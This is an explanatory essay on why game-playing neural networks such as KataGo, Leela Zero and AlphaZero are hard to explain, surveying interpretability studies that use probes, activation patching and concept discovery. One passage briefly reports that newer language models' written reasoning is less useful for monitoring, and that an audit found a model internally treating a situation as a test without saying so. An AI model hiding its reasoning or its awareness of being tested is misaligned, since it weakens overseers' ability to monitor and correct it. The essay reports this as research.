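Giving up the knowledge programmers wrote in makes moves harder to explain if that knowledge was also what let them explain the moves. This was true of GNU Go, where the rows in the K2 printout were names for things its programmers had coded. If Sutton is right, developers who want to win will give up those names. Sutton doesn't regret this. He thinks the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that developers should build in only the methods that can discover such complexity.

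In a 2018 New York Times essay, the mathematician Steven Strogatz made a related argument about AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by the same self-play method. He found it frustrating that the program couldn't explain what it had learned about chess, and imagined a later program that did mathematics. People would learn from it for a while, but as machines kept getting faster, human brains would eventually be unable to keep up.

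Elhage and colleagues make a similar claim about language models. In a paper quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), they warn that the scope for unexpected behaviour grows as these models get larger.

*Reading Made-Up Minds* traces the complaint that a trained network stores what it has learned as numbers with no visible meaning to Minsky and Papert's epilogue to the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*. The networks of 1988 were tiny by today's standards, so if people already found them unreadable, scale can't be the whole explanation.

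### What the programs cost

Wu compares the amount of computing used for training in chip-years, where one chip-year is one processor running for a year. The processors are either graphics chips (GPUs) or Google's own AI chips (TPUs). These differ in speed, so a GPU-year and a TPU-year are only roughly comparable.

The number of weights follows from a network's shape. KataGo's 2020 networks consist of blocks of two layers, and each channel in a layer combines a 3 by 3 neighbourhood from every channel in the layer before. Leaving out some small parts, that gives

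weights ≈ blocks × 2 × 9 × channels²

With 20 blocks and 256 channels, the result is 23.6 million.

| Program | Weights | Training games | Training cost | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | None; hand-made patterns | None | None | Best programs of its kind: 6 kyu |
| Monte Carlo programs, to 2012 | No network; some pattern statistics | Expert games, for MoGo's patterns | Small | Zen: 4 dan |
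| AlphaZero, 2018 | About 24 million | Over 20 million | 41 TPU-years | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |
| ELF OpenGo, 2019 | About 24 million | About 20 million | 74 GPU-years | Won all 20 games against professionals |
| KataGo, 2020 | About 24 million | 4.2 million | 1.4 GPU-years | Stronger than ELF OpenGo |
| KataGo, 2024 | About 73 million | Tens of millions | Years on volunteers' computers | Stronger than the 2020 version |

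KataGo's transformers of 2026 are stronger again.

AlphaZero, ELF OpenGo (Facebook's copy of it) and the 2020 KataGo have networks of the same size. Facebook used about fifty times as much computing power to train ELF OpenGo as Wu used to train KataGo, and got a weaker program. There is no reason to think ELF OpenGo is far harder to explain than KataGo, because a reader of either one faces 24 million unlabelled numbers. This suggests that the computing power used in training does not itself make a program opaque.

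Part of Wu's fiftyfold speedup came from knowledge of Go. KataGo's hand-written inputs and its ownership and score predictions together account for a factor of about 2.6, if their effects multiply. Wu attributes much of the speedup to improvements that could work in other games, which supports Sutton's preference for general methods. But Wu also concludes that AlphaZero is "far from obsoleting" game-specific inputs. Sutton could reply that human knowledge always helps in the short term.

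KataGo's more readable design also needed less computing power. People can interpret its input grids for liberties and ladders, and players can look at the ownership map it produces, but neither makes the weights between input and output easier to interpret.

### More weights

Wu's training run began with a network of 6 blocks and 96 channels, which has about a million weights, and moved up in stages to the largest network after seven and a half days. Someone who read one weight per second would need twelve days for the first network and nine months for the last, and still wouldn't know why either one had played a move. Most of the difficulty in explaining moves came with the step from GNU Go's labelled rules to the first million unlabelled weights, and making the network 24 times larger added somewhat to it.

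The weights also interact. In GNU Go's printout the reasons for a move add up, so a developer can cross out the 13.33 points for the group at H3 and see what is left. A network's units don't allow this. Take one that computes

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

where each input is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. Removing either input removes the whole effect, so it makes no sense to ask how much each contributed. Two inputs have four combinations to check. Twenty have more than a million, and each layer of KataGo's largest 2020 network has 256 channels at every one of the board's 361 points.

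Scale increases the number of combinations, but they make moves harder to explain only because the units replace negative totals with zero. Without that step, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. A player could then list what each input added to a move's score and read the ten largest entries, however many weights there were. Nobody uses such a program because it would play very badly.

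Hand-written programs had a mild form of the same problem. GNU Go had so many patterns that a developer was surprised when changing a couple of them altered twelve test results. This is some evidence for the claim, because GNU Go's method stayed the same while the number of rules grew.

### Reasons that training discards

KataGo learns from the results of its searches but doesn't record the lines of play that led to them. Wu's main training run produced about 241 million training positions. KataGo searched each one with up to 1,000 visits, for a total of up to about 240 billion.

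A developer could save every search tree instead of discarding it, but the archive would be too large to be of much use. Reading 240 billion visits at one per second would take more than 7,000 years. No single tree would contain the reason for a later move either, because when the network gives a move a probability of 0.40 in a new position, that number reflects many searches of more or less similar positions.

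Computing power used *during* a game tends to make moves easier to explain. After ten visits, KataGo may prefer B to A while its search tree contains almost nothing that explains why. After ten thousand, the tree may contain the cut that refutes A, and a player can follow it on the board. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, examined about 200 million chess positions per second. This search did not produce millions of unlabelled weights, because engineers had largely written the machine's method of judging positions by hand.

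It matters a great deal to a Go player whether the computing happens before the game or during it, but the two are connected. A better-trained network needs fewer visits to find a good move, so the decision depends more on the weights and less on a search tree that anyone can inspect.

### Without human games

AlphaGo started from human games, while AlphaGo Zero and KataGo started from random play. This too is a change of method, although replacing the human games with millions of new ones takes a lot of computing power.

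Training on human games made AlphaGo's moves more familiar, but it did not make its weights readable. AlphaGo had learned from human experts first, and it still produced move 37. The network that KataGo now includes for imitating human players is also made of unlabelled weights. When a program plays a known joseki, a teacher can give the textbook reason for it, and students will probably feel that they understand the program, but the program may have chosen the move for another reason.

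Taking human concepts out of the program has a more direct effect on how hard its moves are to explain. KataGo's ladder grids come from ordinary code, which a programmer can read and correct. Leela Zero has no such grids, so whatever it has learned about ladders is in its weights, and researchers had to run experiments to find it. Its developers could have written the ladder code but chose to leave human concepts out. If Wu's measurements also apply to Leela Zero, that choice made training take more computing power too.

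### Moves too good to judge

An explanation is of little use to someone who can't tell whether it is right. If KataGo chooses a quiet move because it will gain two points eighty moves later, a club player can't check that reason, and a professional may not be able to either. This problem grows as the program gets stronger. More computing power generally makes a program stronger, so this problem best fits the claim that computing power makes moves harder to explain, although a better method has the same effect.

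Opacity can also arise without a neural network. Chess programmers have built tables that give the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces. They calculated the results by working backwards from the end of the game, without any training. In some positions, the fastest win takes more than 500 moves. A computer can verify every move, but grandmasters can't explain the purpose of most of them.

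Beisbart defines opacity by how hard an outcome is to understand, which fits this case better than Humphreys's definition. A paragraph is enough to explain the method behind the tables, but people still can't understand the moves. Here computing power is enough to make a move inexplicable, though the difficulty comes from the game itself, since there may be no short reason for the move.

### Size and legibility in other networks

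A direct test would be to train the same kind of network at several sizes and measure how well people understand each one. Researchers have come closest to this with networks that label photographs. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which Conmy, Nanda and colleagues (2025) describe as the attempt to understand the computations behind a network's abilities.

For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel showed people photographs that strongly activated one unit in a network and others that barely activated it. People then saw two new photographs and picked the one they thought would activate the unit more. Guessing gives a score of 50 per cent, and a higher score means that people have grasped what the unit responds to. Over nine networks and more than 130,000 answers, neither the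 size of the network nor the amount of training data had a clear effect on scores. People scored no higher on any of the newer networks than on GoogLeNet, from 2014, and seemed to score lower on the latest ones.

The nine networks differed in design as well as size, so the design could have caused the decline. A later experiment on GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, changed the design but kept the size and training data the same. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, reports that almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret when researchers first studied it. After Cammarata made some ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 per cent of them were.

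The next versions of the improved network spanned a 300-fold range of sizes, and all were broadly legible. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. Cammarata calls the thesis a working hypothesis, and "easily interpretable" is a looser standard than a score on Zimmermann's test. Still, this is the best attempt so far to vary size and design separately, and design, not size, determined whether people could read the neurons.

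### The argument over clean neurons

Cammarata's broader aim was to challenge a theory about why networks are hard to interpret. Researchers had found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, the most famous of which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated things wherever they don't interfere. If so, the combination of things a neuron responds to is more or less arbitrary, and researchers have to separate them before they can study the network.

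Cammarata now thinks this was mostly a misreading. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article on the essay, the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Other neurons seem to start with one pattern and come to detect related ones during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find this mixture baffling.

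The essay also estimates how many neurons can be explained in a language model, Qwen3-32B. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable. The two projects studied different models, but much of the rise comes from better tools and a different standard for what counts as one job. Cammarata admits that the exact figure depends on the chosen thresholds.

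Two November papers support parts of this. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, find that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron added the name John when the text was about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it was about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to do two unrelated jobs if we look only at its inputs, but it adds the same name to the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

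Other researchers were less impressed. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

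Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent can both be roughly right, because labelling a neuron falls far short of explaining what the whole model does with it. GNU Go's developers could explain a move partly because only a handful of reasons counted towards it. Legible patterns alone would not have been enough. If a network's neurons are legible, the next question is how many of them count towards one decision.

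inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a study by pseudonymous researchers, measured something close to this in 23 language models. For each token (a word or part of a word), they kept only the most active neurons and switched off the rest. They then found how many a model had to keep so that its prediction error rose by no more than 2.9 per cent, the rise that Tigges and colleagues had reported for one model. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. It rose in the other three families as well:

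| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

This is the strongest evidence that scale itself adds to opacity, since models in one family are built in much the same way. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, someone reading one label per second would need 79 hours to read the explanation of a single token from the largest Gemma. GNU Go's repaired explanation of K2 had five rows. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 79 hours covers the neurons needed to preserve the whole prediction. Explaining why a model chose one word over another might take far fewer neurons.

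The inputs researchers test also matter. testingthewaters asks whether the neurons would look as clean on gibberish, on new patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, or on prompts designed to make it misbehave, and sensibly proposes that a description of a model's neurons should predict its behaviour better than reading the prompt does. For Go, this means an account of a network's neurons should predict its next move better than a strong player can by looking at the board.

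### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had one of the best-known teams working towards a full explanation of neural networks. On 3 December 2026 the team announced that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where the team can measure its progress. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues against the new direction on the grounds that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful accounts of parts of networks, and that a real understanding of the mechanism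 makes it much easier to work out what is going on.

Difficulty was only one reason for Anthropic's decision. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Similarly, when a Go program has a better network and needs less search, it gets stronger, and less of its work appears in a form that people can read.

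But computing power can also be used to produce explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a language model, one to describe the model's activations in words and the other to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description carried much of the information in the activations. The descriptions became more informative as training went on, and during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 they revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Anthropic does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be its main defence.

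The method works because the copies can already write. A copy of KataGo's network could not describe anything, because the network outputs move probabilities, win rates and scores, and has never learned any language.

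## What researchers have found inside game-playing networks

Someone once challenged AI researchers on an internet forum to know everything that the best Go program has learned about Go. A winner could predict, without running the program, how it would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as an opponent who copies its moves. A winner could also write a new program that plays just like it without copying its weights. The challenge applies to whichever program is currently the best, so anyone who spends three years studying today's KataGo will probably end up understanding a program that no longer qualifies.

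Some readers thought this was impossible. One pointed out that much of what a program has learned might be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board, and there may be no shorter way to write such a sum. Others suggested easier versions, such as a system that answers any question about what the program has learned, or a one-year course that teaches the program's principles to professionals. Nobody has come close to meeting the full challenge, but researchers have managed small parts of it, usually for one concept or one kind of position at a time.

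### Looking for human concepts

A network's activations may contain information about ideas that players already have words for. To find out, researchers train a probe, a simple model that predicts a human concept from the activations. A common kind computes

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

where the a's are the network's activations and p is the predicted probability that the concept is present. The w's and b belong to the probe, and the network's own weights don't change. Suppose a probe uses two activations, with w's of 1.5 and −1 and a b of −1. If the activations are 2 and 1, s is 1 and the probe predicts the concept with probability 0.73. If they are 0 and 1, s is −2 and the probability is 0.12. When such predictions are accurate on positions the probe wasn't trained on, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form.

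Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used this method to look for Go teachers' vocabulary. They collected 10,000 games that volunteers had reviewed for weaker players, and worked mainly with the 9,524 on full-sized boards, which had 458,182 comments. For each position they noted which of 30 common Go terms the comment contained. They also wrote rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls on the board itself.

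They then trained probes on every layer of two networks. One had learned to imitate players from 228,000 games and reached 1 kyu on a Go server. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned from self-play. The scores below are the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen position whose comment contains the term higher than one whose comment doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the probe predicts | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
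|---|---|---|
| Patterns on the board, on average | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Go terms in the comment, on average | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "Pincer" (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "Joseki" | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| "Ko" | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "Eye" | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "Cut" | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Teachers often don't mention an eye that both players can see, so the low score for "eye" doesn't mean that the networks fail to detect eyes. The probes for actual board patterns did very well. Probes predicted those patterns best from early layers and the teachers' terms best from later ones, which suggests that the later layers contain something closer to the abstractions people talk about.

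Some of the high scores may reflect something simpler than the concept itself. Players discuss joseki mostly near the start of a game, so a probe could do fairly well just by tracking how full the board is. But Tomlin and colleagues found that Go terms were easier to predict than ordinary words, and that probes did better on the trained imitation network than on a copy with random weights. Training therefore put relevant information into the activations, even if that information doesn't always exactly match the concept the word names.

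This shows some of the information the networks contain, but it doesn't explain why either network selects one move over another, because a network can contain information that its output doesn't depend on. A probe only finds a correlation, as Tomlin and colleagues acknowledge.

### When the information is there but unused

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained probes to detect chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, at every layer and at many points during its training. The concepts included the parts of the scoring formula in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and 116 others that the researchers wrote themselves. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, yet many of the concepts became readable from its activations, often quite suddenly after about 32,000 of the million training steps.

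Stockfish's concept of imbalance scores the combination of pieces each side has left. Using probes, the researchers could read it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs. When they tried to reproduce the value output with a weighted sum of six Stockfish concepts, imbalance got a weight of almost zero. Probing only the early layers would have suggested that AlphaZero evaluates positions partly by imbalance, which it apparently doesn't.

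Other concepts did seem to matter. When McGrath and colleagues predicted the value output from the numbers of pieces alone, the weight for each kind of piece settled near its conventional value, which for a queen is about nine pawns. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared games by successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He thought the version from step 32,000 valued pieces soundly and the next big improvement was in king safety. The measurements showed these improvements in roughly the same order.

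The study also found that some preferences may have no basis in the game. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known chess opening, many players consider two of Black's replies equally good. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random weights. Two of the resulting networks gave the first reply a probability of about 90 per cent and the second less than 5 per cent, and the other two had nearly the reverse. The difference seems to come from the random starting weights rather than from any advantage on the board. The same could easily be true of a Go program's preferences among joseki.

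Human concepts also explain some parts of a network better than others. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays chess at grandmaster level. They detected ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. In AlphaZero too, many human concepts became no easier to detect after the first half of the network. McGrath and colleagues used an automatic method to find recurring patterns in the later layers' activations and could not explain most of them.

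### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Haoxing Du did this during an internship at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and described the results in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*. Du picked Leela Zero because, unlike KataGo, it gets no hand-written information about ladders. Leela Zero's largest network has 40 blocks of layers with 256 channels each, and 47 million weights.

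Du made 50 pairs of boards, each showing the start of a ladder with Black to move. The two boards in a pair were identical except that one had a ladder breaker, a white stone further along the ladder's path that would let White escape. Leela Zero's policy output gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7 per cent without the breaker and 3.4 per cent with it. So the network responded to a stone some distance away without any tree search.

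This already explains the preference in the way a player would, but Du also wanted to know where in the network it arises, and used activation patching to find out. In outline, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on the board without the breaker and note the probability of the ladder move.
2. Run it on the board with the breaker and save the activations.
3. Run the first board again, but replace some of its activations with the saved ones.
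4. See how far the probability moves towards its value with the breaker.

The network still receives the board without a breaker, but part of its calculation now contains numbers from the other board. If the ladder move's probability collapses, those numbers carried the news about the breaker. If nothing happens, the network's response to the breaker doesn't depend on them. Du measured the effect with the logarithms of the probabilities:

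effect = (patched − without breaker) / (with breaker − without breaker)

The average logarithm was −0.925 without the breaker and −3.375 with it. A patch scores 0 per cent if the average stays at −0.925 and 100 per cent if it falls to −3.375.

Most of the influence passed through one channel. When Du replaced only the activations of channel 118 in the first five blocks, the effect was 79.9 per cent. On the average figures, that would cut the probability of the ladder move from 39.7 to about 5.6 per cent. The next largest effect, from channel 244, was 15.7 per cent. These percentages don't have to add up to 100, because some patches push the output the other way. Channel 118 has 361 activations per block, one for each point on the board, so Du reversed the network's assessment of the ladder by changing 1,805 numbers out of several million.

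The response to the breaker also forms very early. Information can travel only two points per block in Leela Zero, so in one of Du's examples, information about the breaker needs at least four blocks to reach the place where Black would play. The channel's activations for the two boards differ sharply by the fifth block, so the network has done most of this work about as early as its design allows, with 35 blocks remaining.

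Channel 118 seems to signal something like "there is a white stone along this diagonal", and other parts of the network determine whether that matters. It doesn't detect ladders themselves. When Du moved one of the black stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy output changed completely, but the channel looked almost the same. The channel works for only one of the four directions in which a ladder can run, and two students working with Du found a similar early channel for each of the others. A programmer would have written one ladder rule and rotated it, but Leela Zero had to learn each direction separately.

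### The part nobody could trace

To find out how the network produces the signal in channel 118, Du traced the calculation backwards and identified 154 components that seemed important, each a single channel in one of the first four blocks. Together they recovered only 31.5 per cent of the ladder effect, about two-fifths of what channel 118 accounts for, and Du writes that the numbers "are not pretty". The probability of the ladder move would fall from 39.7 per cent to roughly 18 per cent instead of 5.6 per cent.

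A winner of the challenge must write a new program that plays the same way. Du's account doesn't give a programmer enough information to do this even for ladders, which are among the simplest ideas in Go. It identifies which of Leela Zero's channels should contain the answer to a ladder, but doesn't explain how to calculate it.

Du also wanted to know whether the network searches internally, by working through the ladder move by move. A few channels had activations that seemed to play out the ladder across the board, which on their own would have suggested that Leela Zero reads ladders like a person. But when Du tested these channels, they did not affect the network's assessment of the ladder, and Du concluded that it uses simple heuristics instead. That fits the early timing, although the test covered only simple ladders with a single breaking stone, and the network might do something more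 elaborate in harder fights.

The heuristics have limits. Leela Zero was much worse at assessing ladders that were further along, or less far along, than those in Du's main examples. Du suspects that long ladders were rare in the training games, because good players normally stop once they can see who will win. In this case, knowing what the training games contain helps predict where the network will be weak.

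Passing doesn't correspond to any point on the board. Du found that Leela Zero stores most of the information about it along the top edge of its grids, and that activations in the third row from the bottom also raise the probability of a pass. From the weights, Du predicted that the network would be more likely to pass in a position whose best moves lie in that row than in the same position rotated. In a position Du constructed to test this, the probability of passing was two to three times as high as in the rotated versions.

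That oddity would hardly ever make Leela Zero lose a game, but Du predicted it by reading the weights. Of the four questions a player might ask about a program, "When will it fail?" is the hardest to answer by examining the program's internals, and Du's prediction is a small example of someone doing so.

### Concepts that players have no word for

Probes can find only concepts that researchers think to look for. An experienced Go player who commented on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* expects this to cause trouble with liberties, the empty points next to a group. In a real fight, what matters is how many moves the opponent would need to capture the group, which can differ from its number of liberties. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the opponent has to make a preparatory move first. If networks track the number of moves, a probe for the number of liberties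 could give a misleadingly poor result.

The commenter had also looked at a small network trained only to predict a human player's next move, not scores or winners. Some of its activations still formed a recognisable map of who was likely to own each area. Researchers can identify a pattern like this because players have a word for it, territory. Other patterns may be just as useful to the network but meaningless to people.

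Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, tried to find important shapes without deciding in advance what to look for. They removed stones from a position in every possible combination and recorded how KataGo's value output changed, to measure how much a set of stones contributes beyond what each stone contributes separately.

Suppose there are two white stones, A and B, and we measure White's advantage on a scale where zero means even chances:

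| White stones on the board | White's advantage |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | 0.3 |
| B only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1.0 |

The joint effect of the pair is 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5, and it disappears if we remove either stone. With three stones, the method subtracts the effects of each single stone and each pair. The number of boards to evaluate doubles with every stone, so ten stones need 1,024. Zhou and colleagues therefore analysed only five white and five black stones in each position and treated the rest as background.

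Most combinations had almost no effect, but explaining the value output for one position still usually took between 100 and 250 of them, too many to teach anyone. So the researchers looked for smaller groups of stones that recurred in many combinations, and gave each group a share of the effects of the combinations that contained it. They scored 50 such groups with guidance from professional players.

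Some of the scores made sense to the professionals. In one position, two shapes each scored higher than the larger shape that combined them. The players agreed that the extra white stone was a wasted move once the first shape was on the board. In another position, KataGo's network assigned a higher value to a stone that protected four others than to one that did little, and the players agreed.

The players could not explain why changing one stone in another shape made so much difference. The shape made of stones 1, 2, 3 and 4 scored 1.34 in White's favour, but replacing stone 4 with stone 9 gave a shape that scored 1.71 in Black's favour. By itself, the first score would mean a 79 per cent chance of winning for White, and the second a 15 per cent chance. The players also could not explain why a shape in a different game favoured the side it did.

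Zhou and colleagues present these as new insights into Go, but a strange score might instead reflect how the network evaluates strange boards, or how the method divides credit among overlapping shapes. Removing stones produces boards that would never occur in a game, some missing five white stones but no black ones. KataGo learned from games in which the two sides have similar numbers of stones, and the researchers had to correct for its odd evaluations of unbalanced boards. The professionals who judged the shapes also co-wrote the paper, so there was no independent assessment, and nobody tested whether learning the shapes made a player stronger.

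The study describes what KataGo's value output responds to, which is part of what the program computes. It doesn't show whether the shapes affect KataGo's choice between two moves. A natural next test would be to find a position where a baffling shape should change that choice and check whether it does.

### Looking ahead without a search tree

Du's ladders gave no sign that Leela Zero looks ahead internally, but chess researchers have found evidence that a version of Leela Chess Zero does. Leela Chess Zero is a separate program built on the same general plan as AlphaZero. This version is a transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test whether the activations for a future move's square affect the choice of the current move.

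In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept 22,500 that the network they were studying solved and a weaker one didn't. They ran the network without tree search. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate by moving to h4. A player who sees this chooses the knight move because of the rook move. If the network does something similar, the square h4 should affect its choice before any piece has moved there.

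The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle they altered the board, usually by adding, removing or moving one piece, in a way that changed the strong network's preferred move but hardly affected the weak one. Then they copied activations from the altered board into the original, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the player's second move would land reduced the odds of the right first move by enough to lower a 50 per cent probability to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, would on average lower it only to about 37 per cent.

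They also found that one attention head, a part of a transformer that carries information between squares, often carried it from the second move's square back to the first move's. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, setting a single number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million comparable numbers in the network, was enough to cut a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less. A probe could predict where the second move would land with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

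Each of these results could be explained without look-ahead, but it is hard to find one such explanation that covers all of them. The patching shows that the future square matters, and the probe shows that its activations identify the move. Even so, Jenner and colleagues don't claim to know the network's algorithm. They chose unusually tactical positions and tested whether the network looks ahead along one line of play, not whether it compares several. Looking along one line is much less than the tree search a Go program runs outside its network.

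Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero may well work differently here. They play different games, and Leela Zero's network can pass information only to neighbouring points, while Leela Chess Zero's connects any two squares directly. A ladder is also regular enough for a shortcut to work, unlike a knight sacrifice.

### A right answer that the network discards

Even a network that looks ahead correctly may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same Leela Chess Zero network by reading out a policy after each layer, as if that layer were the last. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output ranked another move higher. Using almost the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, almost half of which ended in checkmate.

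The researchers repeated the patching and probing experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found that the look-ahead was working much as before, with somewhat smaller effects. The solutions tended to be risky. In 87.3 per cent of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead. The last layers seemed to bias the network towards safe play. When the researchers adjusted the activations to weaken this bias, the network found the right move in 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

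This study comes closer than the others to explaining why a network chose one move over another. It identifies the rejected move, gives a cause that chess players understand, and changes the cause to see whether the choice changes. It also partly predicts the network's failures, which happen when the winning move looks dangerous.

The complete program will fail less often than the network alone. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, the value output was higher after the right move than after the move the network chose. A tree search that visited both moves should therefore often correct the mistake, unless the policy output gave the right move so little probability that the search barely explored it.

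Du found that some of Leela Zero's late layers counteract the early assessment of the ladder, making the network less confident in the move when no breaker is present. Finding where a network computes something, as with channel 118, therefore isn't enough to predict its move, because later layers can still override the result.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

One of the easier versions of the challenge was to turn a program's knowledge into a course for professionals. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this on a small scale with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

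They looked for concepts in positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, one slightly better than the other. For each position they took the line of play that AlphaZero's tree search preferred and a line that it rated worse. They then looked for a list of numbers v, as simple as possible, that satisfied

v · z(better line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

at every step, where z stands for the activations of one layer and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If the better line's activations are 3 and 1 and the worse line's are 1 and 2, then v = (1, 0) works, since 3 is more than 1. Such a v picks out something that there is more of when AlphaZero's plan succeeds. In some cases they reversed the inequality, to capture plans that avoid something.

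Most of these candidates were useless, so the researchers tested whether each one could be taught to another network. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. A concept passed if this training improved the network more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because they resembled patterns in human games too closely, leaving about 17 of every thousand original candidates.

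Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
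| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Four of the best chess players in the world may have learned new ideas from a few examples, which would be remarkable. But the grandmasters had no comparison group like the one for the student network, where some training used random positions. Schut and colleagues accept that the players may simply have learned to expect counterintuitive moves, though they think this less likely with such experienced players. The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty. Schut and colleagues reasonably describe the study as a proof of concept.

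One puzzle shows what a grandmaster could learn from an AlphaZero solution. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, so that Black would attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward and weakens the black king, so that several moves later White can give up the queen and have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose. A chess player can check every step of this explanation, including what would have happened without the pawn's advance.

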